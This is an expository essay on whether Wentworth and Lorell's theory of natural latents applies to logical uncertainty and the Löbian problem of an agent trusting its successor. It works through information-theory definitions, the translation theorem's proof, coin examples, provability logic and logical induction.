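# Whether the theory of natural latents can handle logical uncertainty and Löbian self-trust

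## The two problems and the terms they need

John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on AI alignment, devised natural latents, a construct in the probabilistic theory of concepts, to answer a question about translation: when must two reasoners who make the same predictions about the world also share the concepts behind those predictions? Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about mathematics, such as not knowing the answer to a long multiplication before working it out, even though the two numbers already determine it. Löbian self-trust is a problem for an agent that acts on what it can prove and must decide whether to rely on another agent, or on its own later self, that acts on proofs in the same way. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 blocks the obvious solution. Whether the theory of natural latents applies to either problem is an open question.

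### Two reasoners with the same predictions

Suppose Alice and Bob watch the same stream of numbers. Alice thinks of them as rolls of one biased die, while Bob predicts them with a large neural network with messy internals. Whenever they try to bet against each other, they offer the same odds. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024) uses this case to pose the translation problem, in which Alice wants to know whether anything inside Bob's network corresponds to her concept of the die's bias.

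The numbers are observables. The bias is a latent variable, which a reasoner posits to explain observations but does not observe. Much of ordinary thought uses latent variables. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, an introduction to Wentworth and Lorell's work, gives the example of a ball. Nobody observes "balls in general", and a brain infers even one particular ball from sights and touches.

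Two models can make exactly the same testable predictions and still have radically different internal structures. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) connect this problem with the philosopher W. V. Quine, who popularized it. Their answer is that if Alice's latent satisfies mediation and redundancy, it is guaranteed to be a function of any latent with which Bob fully explains the connection between the observables. Alice and Bob may disagree about other parts of the world, but they must assign the same probabilities to those observables. Much of what follows depends on this last requirement.

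The practical interest in natural latents comes from AI. Researchers who look inside a neural network want to match what they find with things people recognize. Human values also refer to latents, such as friends and trees, which people cared about long before anyone knew of the quantum fields that make them up.

### An agent and its successor

The trust problem begins with an agent that can create a successor, either by building another agent or by rewriting its own code. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines trust relative to a set of possible modifications. One agent trusts another when, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other in any of those ways. A set of properties "tiles" when an agent with those properties has no motive to change them over time. The word comes from the way a tile pattern repeats across a plane.

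Yudkowsky (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, argued that a self-modifying agent should use proof to check its rewrites because risks accumulate. An agent that rewrites itself a thousand times, with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster each time, has about a 63% chance of disaster overall. Testing each new version on sample problems leaves a risk of this kind at every step, but if the axioms are true, the thousandth proof is as reliable as the first. Yudkowsky made this argument only for certain kinds of self-modification at some stages of an agent's development. He called the formal model very far from how a realistic AI would work, but defended it on the grounds that someone who cannot solve the simple version is unlikely to solve the realistic one.

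The agent cannot realistically check each of its successor's future actions, especially if the successor is cleverer. It needs a general argument, roughly that whatever the successor proves to be safe really is safe. If the successor reasons in the same formal theory as the agent, that argument requires the theory to prove that its own proofs can be trusted, which Löb's theorem obstructs.

### Measuring information with one coin

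The translation problem needs a way of measuring how much one variable reveals about another. The definitions below are textbook information theory.

A random variable is a quantity that can take different values, each with some probability. Suppose a bag holds a fair coin and a coin with heads on both sides. Someone draws a coin at random, keeps it hidden and flips it twice. Let C be the type of coin, X₁ the result of the first flip and X₂ the result of the second. X₁ and X₂ are observables, and C is latent.

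Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. The entropy of X is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), summed over the possible values of X. A choice between two equally likely values has an entropy of one bit, so H(C) = 1. The first flip lands heads with probability 3/4, because the fair coin contributes 1/4 and the two-headed coin 1/2. This makes the flip easier to guess than C, and its entropy is lower, with H(X₁) ≈ 0.81. A variable whose value is certain has zero entropy.

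Conditional entropy, H(C | X₁), is the average uncertainty about C that remains after one sees X₁. If the flip lands tails, the coin must be fair, so no uncertainty remains. If it lands heads, the coin is fair with probability 1/3, which leaves 0.92 bits. Heads comes up three times in four, so the average is 0.69 bits. After ten flips of the hidden coin, the average is about 0.006 bits. Conditional entropy is zero exactly when the second variable determines the first, so a small value means that C is almost a function of what one has seen. Wentworth and Lorell mean this when they call one latent approximately a function of another.

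Mutual information is how much learning one variable reduces the entropy of another, on average: I(X₁; X₂) = H(X₁) − H(X₁ | X₂). The two flips have 0.07 bits of mutual information because a first head makes the two-headed coin more likely, which raises the probability of a second head from 3/4 to 5/6.

Conditional mutual information, I(X₁; X₂ | C), measures how much information X₁ gives about X₂ to someone who already knows C. Here it is zero, because once one knows which coin is in play, the first flip gives no further information about the second. The flips are therefore independent given C. Conditioning can also increase mutual information. Suppose a fair coin is flipped twice and D records whether the two results agree. The flips share no information, but anyone who knows D can work out the second flip from the first, so I(X₁; X₂ | D) is one bit.

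The chain rule lets one break up uncertainty about several variables and take the pieces in any order. For entropy it reads H(C, X₁) = H(C) + H(X₁ | C), and equally H(X₁) + H(C | X₁). With the coin from the bag, the first order gives 1 + 0.50 and the second 0.81 + 0.69, and both come to 1.50 bits. Mutual information has a chain rule of its own:

I(X₁; X₂, C) = I(X₁; C) + I(X₁; X₂ | C) = I(X₁; X₂) + I(X₁; C | X₂).

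In numbers, 0.31 + 0 = 0.07 + 0.24. Because I(X₁; X₂ | C) is zero and mutual information is never negative, X₂ cannot carry more information about X₁ than C does. Any information one flip carries about the other has to pass through the coin. Wentworth and Lorell give the same picture as the intuition behind their main theorem.

### Proofs, and arithmetic about proofs

The trust problem needs a different set of terms, taken from logic. A formal theory consists of a precise language, a list of starting sentences called axioms, and rules for deriving new sentences from old ones. A proof is a finite list of sentences in which each is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, and the last sentence is the theorem. A simple program can check a proof by testing each line.

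The standard example is Peano arithmetic, a theory of the whole numbers with axioms for zero, adding one, addition, multiplication and proof by induction. Kurt Gödel showed around 1930 that it can also express statements about proofs, by coding sentences and proofs as numbers. For instance, if each symbol gets a digit, with 1 for "0" and 2 for "=", the sentence "0 = 0" becomes the number 121. A proof is a list of sentences, so with one more digit as a separator it becomes a single, much longer number. Since a program can check proofs, "the number n codes a proof of the sentence with code m" describes a calculation on two numbers, and Peano arithmetic can express any such calculation.

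For any sentence φ, the statement "some number codes a proof of φ" is itself a sentence of arithmetic, which logicians abbreviate as □φ. The box is the provability operator, and it refers to proofs of any length in one given theory.

φ and □φ are different sentences. If φ is "0 = 0", then φ is about zero, whereas □φ is about the existence of a number that codes a proof of φ. If Peano arithmetic proves φ, then it also proves □φ, because one can compute the code of the actual proof and verify it within arithmetic. The sentence □φ → φ, "if φ is provable then φ is true", expresses the converse. These sentences, one for each φ, make up the soundness schema. Almost everyone who uses Peano arithmetic believes all of them, but the theory itself proves very few.

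Let φ be the sentence "opening this valve is safe". If the successor opens valves only after it finds a proof of safety, then an agent that sees it reach for the valve can conclude □φ, but the agent wants to know whether φ is true.

### Uncertainty about the world and uncertainty about mathematics

Nobody knows how a hidden coin will land, and no amount of thought would reveal it, so someone has to look. Nobody knows whether the digit of π in decimal place 10¹⁰⁰ is even either, but this is a different kind of ignorance. Looking at the world would not help, because the definition of π already fixes the answer and nobody has done the computation.

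Ordinary probability theory can represent uncertainty about the coin but not about the digit. A coherent distribution, which is an assignment of probabilities that obeys the probability axioms, must give every provable sentence probability 1. A long enough calculation would prove either "the digit is even" or "the digit is odd", so a coherent reasoner gives one of these sentences probability 1 and the other probability 0, and for that reasoner the digit has zero entropy. Betting on the digit at even odds is sensible, but it violates the standard axioms. Philosophers use the term logical omniscience for the underlying assumption that the reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what it knows.

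*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the assumption with Alexei, a video game player who can hold the entire game in his head. He may not know which game he is playing, but for any given game he knows exactly what each sequence of button presses will do. Another character, Emmy, lives inside the world she is trying to influence. She is smaller than that world and cannot store even one complete and accurate hypothesis about it, so she cannot use the usual method of listing possible worlds and crossing them off. Any physical reasoner is in Emmy's position. The paper lists logical uncertainty, which it describes as the problem of combining logic with probability, among the major open problems in the theory of such agents.

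Wentworth and Lorell's Alice and Bob are Bayesian agents, who hold probabilities and revise them on evidence. The standard theory of such agents assumes that they are logically omniscient. The agents in the trust problem must search for proofs and may fail to find them, so they are not omniscient, but in the basic version of the problem they have no probabilities.

### Where the two lines of work came from

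Work on tiling agents began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Herreshoff refined their first results at workshops in November 2012 and April 2013. Yudkowsky released a draft in June 2013 that left open the case of agents who reason with probabilities, and Demski and colleagues sketched some results for such agents in 2025. Natural latents came out of Wentworth's plan to understand agency through natural abstractions, which he described in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022). The post *Natural Latents: The Math* (2023) then condensed various examples of natural abstraction into general conditions that are robust to approximation.

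An agent can hardly trust its successor to do what is safe unless the successor's concept of safety matches its own. A guarantee of translation between the two reasoners might therefore supply part of what trust requires. But the guarantee may not apply here, because it concerns random variables under a shared probability distribution, while Löb's theorem concerns sentences and their proofs in a formal theory.

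The theory of natural latents can extend to the trust problem only if its conditions make sense when the two reasoners are unsure about mathematics as well as the world. A shared concept must also give the agent some justification for inferring φ from □φ, or for a probabilistic version of that step. If it gives none, the two theories are formally separate, and an agent could satisfy every natural latent condition and still face Löb's obstacle unchanged. No published work appears to settle this, and several arguments on either side are new and have had no outside review.

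## What the natural latent conditions guarantee

Alice can examine her own model but usually not Bob's, so a guarantee of translation must depend mainly on properties of her latent. The natural latent conditions provide this guarantee for a broad class of models, and the proof for two observables takes a few lines.

### Mediation and redundancy

Let X₁ and X₂ be two observables, for instance two small patches of a photograph of a bicycle, and let Λ be a latent variable. Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂ when they are independent given Λ:

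P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

Few real cases satisfy the mediation condition exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell define an approximation error for it. For two observables, this error is the conditional mutual information I(X₁; X₂ | Λ).

Redundancy comes in two versions. In the deterministic version, each observable determines Λ on its own, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. The colour of the bicycle comes close to this, because almost any patch shows it. The errors H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) measure how far the condition is from holding exactly.

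The stochastic version requires only that X₂ give no further information about Λ once X₁ is known, and vice versa. The errors are I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) and I(Λ; X₁ | X₂). Λ may contain noise that neither observable reveals. Every deterministic natural latent is also a stochastic one, because X₂ cannot remove more uncertainty about Λ than remains once X₁ is known.

With more than two observables, strong redundancy requires that each one alone determines Λ. Weak redundancy requires only that Λ can be recovered from the rest when any one observable is left out. A single roll of a biased die reveals little about the bias, but any 999 rolls out of 1000 give nearly the same estimate of it.

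### An example with three coins

Let S, A and B be the results of three fair coin tosses. X₁ consists of S and A, and X₂ consists of S and B. Each observable has 2 bits of entropy, but together they have only 3 because both contain S, so their mutual information is 1 bit. The table gives the errors, in bits, of four candidate latents. Where a cell holds two numbers, the first is for someone who sees X₁ and the second is for someone who sees X₂.

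| Candidate latent | Mediation error | Deterministic redundancy errors | Stochastic redundancy errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| S | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| S together with A | 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| S together with an unrelated coin R | 0 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |

The shared coin S satisfies every condition exactly. A constant is trivially redundant but fails mediation, because X₁ and X₂ remain dependent given it. Adding A to S preserves mediation but breaks redundancy, because X₂ carries no information about A. Adding R to S breaks only the deterministic version of redundancy, because neither observable determines R.

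In a grid with the four values of X₁ as rows and the four values of X₂ as columns, half of the sixteen cells are impossible because S would have to be heads in one observable and tails in the other. The other eight cells form two separate blocks, one for each value of S. Within a block, the row gives no information about the column.

Every exact natural latent over two observables has this form. Wentworth and Lorell show that one exists if and only if X₁ and X₂ are independent given the value of some deterministic constraint, f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), that holds between them. If every combination of values has positive probability, the whole grid is a single block, and an exact natural latent exists only when X₁ and X₂ are independent, in which case a constant is a natural latent.

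Few combinations in the physical world are strictly impossible, so the interesting cases are approximate. One of Wentworth and Lorell's examples is a gas at equilibrium in a container. Any chunk that is not too small gives almost the same estimate of the temperature, and the detailed states of distant chunks are nearly independent given that temperature. Another example is a process in which one component of the state stays fixed for a long time while everything else mixes thoroughly. The fixed component is an approximate natural latent between an early state and a late one. Many distributions have no natural latent, even approximately, and the theory doesn't help Alice with those.

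### The translation theorem

Alice's model assigns probabilities to X₁, X₂ and a latent Λ, and Bob's assigns them to X₁, X₂ and a latent Λ′. Suppose Alice and Bob divide their observations into X₁ and X₂ in the same way and assign exactly the same joint distribution to X₁ and X₂. Suppose also that each latent mediates between X₁ and X₂ in its own model, though neither latent has to correspond to anything in the world. Under these premises, the theorem is that Alice can be certain that Λ is a function of Λ′, whichever mediating latent Bob uses, if and only if Λ is also redundant.

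For the "only if" half, suppose Λ must be a function of whatever latent Bob uses. Bob can use X₁ itself, which trivially mediates between X₁ and X₂ because once X₁ is known, X₂ reveals nothing more about it. Λ must therefore be a function of X₁. Bob could equally use X₂, so Λ must be a function of X₂ as well, which gives redundancy. Without the premise that Alice's own latent mediates, the result would be empty, because she could always use a constant, which is a function of everything but explains nothing she observes.

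In the three-coin example, S is a function of every latent Bob could use. He might use X₁, or all three coins. He might also toss another coin R and store two bits, R and whether R matches S. Neither bit alone reveals anything about S, but together they determine it. The theorem guarantees that Bob's latent contains the information, though it may be in an awkward form.

If Bob's latent is also natural, each latent is a function of the other, so the two are the same concept. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, meaning every other mediator contains all its information, and the largest redundant variable, meaning it contains all the information in every other redundant variable.

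The guarantee fails without the premise of shared probabilities. Suppose Alice believes that X₁ and X₂ share the coin S, while Bob believes that they consist of four unrelated coins. In Bob's model X₁ and X₂ are independent, so a constant mediates between them, and a constant contains no information about S. Alice's latent therefore has no counterpart in Bob's model, even though it satisfies both conditions perfectly.

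### Proof for two observables

Wentworth and Lorell prove the "if" half with diagrams of probabilistic dependence. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*, a comment on their paper, replaces the diagrams with entropies, and the argument below is in the same style. The claim is that

H(Λ | Λ′) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ′) + H(Λ | X₁) + H(Λ | X₂).

On the right are Bob's mediation error and Alice's two redundancy errors. If all three are zero, Λ is exactly a function of Λ′.

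The algebra needs a joint distribution over all four variables, and neither model supplies one because neither contains both latents. One can build it by starting with the shared distribution over X₁ and X₂, attaching Λ with the probabilities that Alice's model gives it for each pair of values, and attaching Λ′ in the same way from Bob's model. The result matches Alice's model on X₁, X₂ and Λ, and Bob's on X₁, X₂ and Λ′. The proof uses the shared distribution here, because no joint distribution could match both models if they differed on X₁ and X₂.

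The algebra has three steps.

1. By the definition of conditional mutual information, H(Λ | Λ′) = I(Λ; X₁ | Λ′) + H(Λ | X₁, Λ′). Extra knowledge never raises entropy on average, so the last term is at most H(Λ | X₁).

2. Apply the chain rule to the information that X₁ gives about X₂ and Λ together, for someone who knows Λ′. Taking Λ first gives I(X₁; Λ | Λ′) + I(X₁; X₂ | Λ, Λ′). A second use of the chain rule, taking X₂ first, gives I(X₁; X₂ | Λ′) + I(X₁; Λ | X₂, Λ′). The two sums are equal. Mutual information is never negative, so one may drop the second term of the first sum, which leaves I(X₁; Λ | Λ′) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ′) + I(X₁; Λ | X₂, Λ′).

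3. X₁ cannot remove more uncertainty about Λ than there is, so I(X₁; Λ | X₂, Λ′) is at most H(Λ | X₂, Λ′), which is at most H(Λ | X₂).

Combining the three gives the claim. The proof also uses the equality I(Λ; X₁ | Λ′) = I(X₁; Λ | Λ′), which is a third use of the chain rule, here the chain rule for entropy.

The diagram proof makes the same argument visually. It starts with arrows from Bob's latent, Λ′, to X₁ and X₂. Redundancy lets us attach one copy of Λ to X₁ and another to X₂, and each copy adds one redundancy error. Removing X₁ and X₂ leaves Λ′ between the two copies of Λ, which are therefore independent given Λ′. A variable can be independent of its own copy only if nothing about it remains uncertain, so Λ′ must determine Λ.

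*Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* acknowledges that putting latents into a joint distribution at all may seem philosophically suspect. As an alternative, it replaces entropy with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string, and the derivation still holds almost unchanged.

### Numbers for the approximate case

Let Λ be a fair bit, and let X₁ and X₂ be two copies of it, each flipped by accident with probability 0.01, independently of the other. All four combinations of X₁ and X₂ can occur and the two are not independent, so no exact natural latent exists. The hidden bit is still a good approximate one. It mediates exactly, and each redundancy error is

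−0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.081 bits.

If Bob's latent Λ′ mediates exactly, the uncertainty about Alice's latent Λ given Λ′ is at most 0 + 0.081 + 0.081, or about 0.16 bits, out of the 1 bit that Λ contains. By a standard inequality, the best guess at a variable is wrong with probability at most half its conditional entropy in bits, so someone who knows Bob's latent can guess Alice's bit with an error rate of at most about 8%. The 0.16-bit bound need not be tight. If Bob's latent is X₁, the uncertainty is 0.081 bits.

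*Approximately Deterministic Natural Latents* cautions that low conditional entropy may not match other senses of "approximately determined". Low entropy is a more demanding standard than being guessable with high probability. For example, a variable that is blank 99% of the time and otherwise a random string of a thousand bits has an entropy of about 10 bits, even though the guess "blank" is nearly always right.

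Wentworth and Lorell work through an example in which one latent only mediates and the other is only redundant. Carol has a coin of unknown bias, and every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely to her. She flips it 1000 times and notes the median, which is effectively the side that came up more often, then does the same with another 1000 flips. The two batches are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates exactly. The median of the first batch is almost redundant, because the second batch nearly always has the same median. Given the second batch, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median remain, nearly all of it from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half, where either side could come up more often. The general form of their theorem adds the mediation error to twice the larger redundancy error, which gives a bound of about 0.12 bits. Counting the two redundancy errors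 separately halves the bound to 0.058 bits, because the first batch determines its own median without error. Translation works in only one direction, since the bias nearly determines the median but the median leaves the bias highly uncertain.

The error bound gets worse as the number of observables grows, so it is poor for 1000 separate die rolls. Treating the first 500 rolls as X₁ and the last 500 as X₂ gives a much better bound.

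### From noisy latents to deterministic ones

Stochastic natural latents are easier to find in data. One looks for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two, and the observed variables can serve as candidates for the latent. However, stochastic latents give a weaker guarantee. If Alice's latent is S together with the unrelated coin R, and Bob's is S, then Alice's is not a function of Bob's. The guarantee is only that Alice's latent gives no further information about the observables to someone who knows Bob's. The March 2025 version of the paper by Wentworth and Lorell relied on this weaker guarantee.

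In the exact case, the difference between stochastic and deterministic natural latents hardly matters, because any stochastic natural latent amounts to the block label plus noise, and one can discard the noise. A reader's comment on the post *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* gives an example. Suppose a mirror fogs up and skin develops goose pimples at about the same temperature. Given the temperature, the mirror and the skin reveal almost nothing about each other, and someone who has seen the mirror learns almost nothing more about the temperature from the skin. Each reveals only whether the temperature has crossed the threshold, and that coarser variable is a deterministic natural latent.

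Whether the same holds when the conditions are only approximate proved far harder to settle. *$500 Bounty Problem* offered a reward for an answer, and in August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof, according to which errors of ε in the stochastic conditions lead to errors of at most 9ε in the deterministic ones. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood then found an invalid step that nobody could repair. In August 2026 Lorell, in *Redux*, presented a different proof, which he had developed with the help of large language models and verified with Lean, a program that checks formal proofs mechanically. The theorem concerns the sum of the errors. For any stochastic latent V over X₁ and X₂ there is a deterministic function Γ of the observables such that

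I(X₁; X₂ | Γ) + H(Γ | X₁) + H(Γ | X₂) ≤ C · [ I(X₁; X₂ | V) + I(V; X₂ | X₁) + I(V; X₁ | X₂) ],

where the constant C is the same for every distribution over finitely many values.

Lorell's proof gives C = 1771. Contributors in the comments under *Redux* lowered this to 698 and then 96, and one reported that C cannot be lower than about 1.948. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* had earlier found a worst ratio of about 1.82 in a numerical search. Another commenter, who had independently formalized the conjecture in Lean, confirmed that the proof also establishes that version. A further contributor reported an extension to any number of observables, with a constant that depends on the number. The result is therefore better verified than most informal mathematics, but Lorell considered the proof too unwieldy to write in prose, and nobody yet has a simple explanation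 of why the result is true.

Whether the theorem is useful in practice depends on the size of C. A constant latent is deterministic, has no redundancy error, and has a mediation error of I(X₁; X₂), so a total error of I(X₁; X₂) is always achievable. When the observables share one bit of information, a theorem with C = 96 therefore adds nothing unless the stochastic latent's errors sum to less than about 0.01 bits. Actual errors can be far smaller than the theorem's bound. For the two noisy copies of a bit, the hidden bit is a stochastic latent with a total error of 0.12 bits, and X₁, used as a deterministic latent, has a total error of 0.14 bits.

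The theorem needs to be about the sum of the mediation and redundancy errors, because a deterministic latent cannot always match a random one on mediation while keeping its redundancy error within a bounded factor. A commenter posted a counterexample showing this and attributed it to the AI model Claude Opus 5. In the simplest setting, X₁ is a fair bit and X₂ is a copy flipped 1% of the time. Let V reveal X₁ one time in a hundred and otherwise be blank. Its redundancy error is only 0.0008 bits, and its mediation error is slightly lower than that of a constant. A deterministic latent that does at least as well on mediation cannot be constant, and every non-constant one has a redundancy error of at least 0.081 bits, a hundred times as much. Making V reveal X₁ more rarely can make this ratio arbitrarily large. The gap arises because a random latent can mix revealing X₁ with being blank in any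 proportion, which a deterministic latent cannot do.

### Information that only a combination carries

Redundancy requires each part to carry the whole latent, so a fact that can be learned only by combining several parts fails the condition. This objection does not appear to have been published in quite this form, and the examples that follow are new. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent fair coins and D records whether they match. Neither coin alone gives any information about D, so both redundancy errors are one bit. Yet D may be what someone cares about, as when two halves of a key open a lock only if they fit together.

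Regrouping the parts sometimes turns a variable into a natural latent. Suppose the last of four fair coins is rigged so that the third and fourth match exactly when the first and second do. No single coin reveals whether there is a match. But if X₁ is the first pair and X₂ the second, each pair reveals it, and the pairs are independent given whether there is a match. The match is then an exact natural latent, and the translation theorem applies in full. However, Alice and Bob must agree to divide the coins this way, and the theory provides no method for finding the right division.

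One can instead use weak redundancy, which requires the latent to be recoverable from the parts when any one of them is left out. The four coins then have a natural latent without regrouping, because any three fix the fourth. That latent is the outcome of all four coins. Every latent that makes the coins independent must determine each of them, so Bob must have this one, but it copies the data without summarizing it.

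A comment under *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* suggests ranking the possibilities between these extremes. One chooses a collection of subsets of the observables, each of which must determine the latent, and prefers latents that allow a large collection of small subsets. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, which Harwood introduces through data compression in *Condensation* (2026), is a separate approach to choosing latents.

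None of these replies works for D when there are only two coins. The coins are independent, so Bob can predict them perfectly with a constant latent, and D is not a function of a constant. A better definition of a natural latent would not change this. The objection is therefore a problem for the theory as an account of which concepts are worth having, but it does not affect the translation theorem.

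### What the proofs use

The argument that Bob's latent determines Alice's depends on the following.

- One distribution over X₁ and X₂, which Alice and Bob share exactly. Without it there is no joint distribution in which to compare the two latents. Wentworth and Lorell bound the effect of errors in mediation and redundancy, but not the effect of disagreement about the observables.
- A shared division of the observables into X₁ and X₂, and a latent on Bob's side that mediates between them in his own model.
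- The probability axioms. They ensure that mutual information is never negative, which is what allows the proof to drop a term in its second step. They also give a mathematical fact, such as the distant digit of π, zero entropy, so the inequality has nothing to bound.
- The chain rule, which the proof uses twice for mutual information and once for entropy. A measure of uncertainty that depended on the order in which one learned things would break the second step.
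- No limit on computation. "Λ is a function of Λ′" means that some function exists, however long it takes to evaluate. Bob could store the shared coin S as a thousand-digit number with two large prime factors for heads and three for tails. The conditional entropy of S given that number is zero, but Alice knows of no practical way to read the coin from it.

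## Natural latents over mathematical facts

The algebra behind the translation theorem still works if X₁ and X₂ are the answers to two mathematical questions rather than physical quantities, as long as Alice and Bob have probabilities for those answers. Whether the theorem then guarantees anything depends on where the probabilities come from.

### Two programs that count primes

Suppose two programs each count the primes below 10⁴⁰ and print whether the count is odd or even. One uses a sieve and the other uses a formula from analytic number theory, and mathematicians have proved both correct. Let X₁ and X₂ be their outputs. This example and the conclusions it supports are new, and no outside reviewer has checked them.

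Alice cannot finish either calculation and has no reason to favour odd over even. She gives probability 1/2 to both programs printing "odd", 1/2 to both printing "even", and 0 to a mismatch. The outputs therefore share one bit of information under her probabilities. The parity of the count determines both outputs, and each output alone reveals the parity, so the parity is an exact natural latent for Alice, like the shared coin S in the three-coin example.

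For a coherent reasoner, the parity has zero entropy, like the distant digit of π, so the outputs share zero bits. Any deterministic natural latent is a function of X₁, which never varies, so the latent is constant. The same is true of every question that a finite calculation could answer, however long it would take.

Alice's four probabilities satisfy the probability axioms by themselves. They add up to 1, and the proof of the translation theorem works for them unchanged because it involves only X₁, X₂ and the latents. They conflict with the axioms once we add the sentences of arithmetic that imply the answer. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues explain why in *Logical Induction* (2016). If φ is a theorem, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ, and the axioms never allow a sentence to be more probable than something it implies. A coherent reasoner must therefore be at least as sure of φ as of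 1 + 1 = 2. They report that this problem was recognized at least as early as 1950, by I. J. Good. Later writers proposed waiving the requirement until someone proves the implication, but that leaves open what to believe before then.

This gap is a problem because the translation theorem needs Alice and Bob to agree. Alice chose 1/2 because she could think of nothing that favoured either answer. Bob might assign 80% to "odd" on a hunch, and the probability axioms give no reason to prefer her number to his.

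### Sentences that arithmetic leaves open

A coherent distribution can be uncertain about undecidable sentences, which Peano arithmetic neither proves nor refutes. The sentences "no number codes a proof of 0 = 1" and "no number codes a proof of 0 = 2" each amount to the claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic cannot prove this claim if it is consistent, and it cannot refute the claim if its theorems are true. It does prove that the two sentences are equivalent, because a proof of either equation can be extended to a proof of the other.

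A coherent reasoner may therefore give probability 1/2 to both sentences being true and 1/2 to both being false. Their shared truth value is an exact natural latent with one bit of entropy, so the collapse is not total. However, the mathematical questions people are usually uncertain about are decidable, such as the digits of π, the parity of a count of primes, or the output of a given program after a million steps. Whether a successor will find a proof of some sentence within an hour is also decidable.

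### Wentworth's attempt to postpone the problem

Wentworth wrote about uncertainty over computation well before he and Lorell formulated natural latents. His post *Motivating Abstraction-First Decision Theory* (2020) starts with an environment that runs two copies of one program. Both copies know the whole set-up, and the outcome depends on both their choices. Functional decision theory, which treats an agent as choosing the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs, recommends that each copy act as if it were choosing for both. Wentworth hoped to reach a similar conclusion from a description of the situation, without stipulating what an agent should do.

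He argued that calling a running program an agent is a way of summarizing it. The summary keeps the fact that the program's output maximizes some objective for a given input, and discards the loops, function calls and data structures. He counts a summary as valid when the low-level details of separate components are independent given their summaries, which is essentially the mediation condition. Separate summaries of the two copies fail this condition because the discarded details are the same in both. A single summary that covers both copies and their source code can satisfy it.

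Wentworth saw a serious gap in this argument. The outcome depends only on what the copies do, so it is unclear why their shared internals should matter. One possible reply is that the agent must treat its own input-output behaviour as unknown, even though it has its own source code. That is logical uncertainty, and Wentworth wanted an approach that did not "explicitly drag in logical uncertainty until much later", even if logical uncertainty was a correct way to think about the problem. He also left open the case of two programs that compute the same function but have no common origin.

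The prime-counting programs are an example of that case. Their low-level details have nothing in common, so separate summaries satisfy Wentworth's condition, yet their outputs are certain to match. Both outputs depend on the same mathematical fact, which someone who has read both source codes but cannot run them still does not know.

One commenter replied that logical uncertainty cannot be avoided, and quoted an older post with an example from Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein. In the example, a Rube Goldberg machine drops a ball into one of several chutes. The machine's design and the laws of physics determine which chute, but the calculation is too hard for the available computer. The commenter asked whether a simplified model of physics that gives each chute a probability wasn't a method for handling logical uncertainty.

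Wentworth answered that people mainly use abstraction for something closer to statistical mechanics, where they have a summary of a system but lack data about its many details. Someone who hears that a tree is nearby does not know its species or the shape of its branches. A New York City street map omits the potholes. Most people who run a Python script do not know what the transistors do. Wentworth conceded that this last case might be logical uncertainty for some people, but not for him, because he did not know the details of the chip's architecture.

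The commenter then argued more narrowly that a model of a person as an agent may contradict low-level facts one already has, and that someone who sets those facts aside uses the same model, and gets the same benefits, as someone who never had them. Wentworth replied that every abstraction is valid only for certain questions, roughly those about things that are far apart, so one never has to set aside contradictory facts.

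His reply works for trees and maps, where the missing knowledge is empirical. It does not work for an agent that has built its successor. The agent has the successor's complete source code, and may know its inputs too, so it already has all the low-level data. It is uncertain about what the successor will prove only because it has not done the computation.

*Even if you know everything about a system* records a related disagreement about whether someone who knows a system completely has any uncertainty left, with the temperature of a gas as one example. The writer at first told Wentworth that someone who knows everything should throw the probabilistic model away. Wentworth half agreed, saying that the uncertainty is in the model and not in the world, and the writer concluded that the model was probably worth keeping. This suggests another way around the collapse, in which a reasoner who knows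 the parity of the prime count keeps using a model that treats it as a coin flip. But Alice and Bob would have to ignore the same facts, and the theory of natural latents has no rule for choosing which.

### Prices for mathematical sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues offer a more principled source of probabilities. They start from the Dutch book argument, a standard defence of the probability axioms. Anyone whose probabilities violate the axioms will accept some set of bets that loses money however things turn out. Avoiding every such loss is too much to require in mathematics, because a bookie can always win by knowing one theorem that the reasoner does not. They therefore require only that no bookie who computes efficiently can win an unlimited amount. *Why I'm not a Bayesian* calls this approach Garrabrant induction and presents it as a way to keep degrees of belief without requiring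 logical omniscience.

"Logical Induction" describes a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. On each day n, the reasoner sets a price Pₙ(φ) between $0 and $1 for every sentence φ. A share of φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents corresponds to a probability of 50%.

Meanwhile, a deductive process outputs a finite list of theorems each day, and each list includes all the earlier ones. In the paper's main example, the list for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner's task is to assign sensible probabilities to sentences before their proofs appear.

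A trader is a program that decides each day which shares to buy and sell. It may look at all prices up to and including that day's. Its running time on day n must be polynomial, meaning below some fixed power of n. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so that a tiny price change never switches it abruptly from buying to selling. Continuity also allows the market to price sentences about its own prices without contradiction.

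Traders need a way to value shares in sentences that nobody has yet proved or refuted. An assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence is plausible on day n if it respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes every theorem published by then true. A plausible assignment may still conflict with arithmetic in a way nobody has discovered. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, over all days and all plausible assignments, never falls below some fixed level but has no upper limit.

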